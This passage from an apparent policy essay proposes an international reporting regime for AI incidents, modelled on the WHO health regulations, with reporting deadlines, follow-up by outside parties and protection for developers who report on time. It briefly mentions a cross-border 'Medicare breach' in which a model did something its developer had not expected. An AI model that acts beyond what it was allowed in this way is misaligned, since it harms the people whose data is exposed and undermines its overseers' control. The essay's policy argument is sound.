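An AI version of the test might cover whether an incident caused serious harm, whether the model did something its developer had not expected, whether the incident affected another country, and whether that country might mistake it for an attack. The Medicare breach was unexpected and crossed a border, so it would have met the test regardless of how much harm it caused. If OpenAI and the American government had kept to the 72-hour limit, Australia could have known about the breach by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did.

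The regulations also let the WHO follow up reports from doctors, journalists and others, and a government then has 24 hours to reply. A similar rule would suit AI incidents, since victims and outside researchers have sometimes raised the alarm before the developer did. But the regulations set no penalty for a late reply. The WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, and China replied two days later.

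Reporting can also harm the country that reports. South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. A developer that expected to lose its licence for reporting an accident honestly would have a similar reason to stay silent. An AI agreement should therefore guarantee that an accident reported on time will not by itself lead to sanctions, though the developer would still have to repair the fault and compensate victims. Deliberate concealment should count as a separate violation, even if the accident did little harm.
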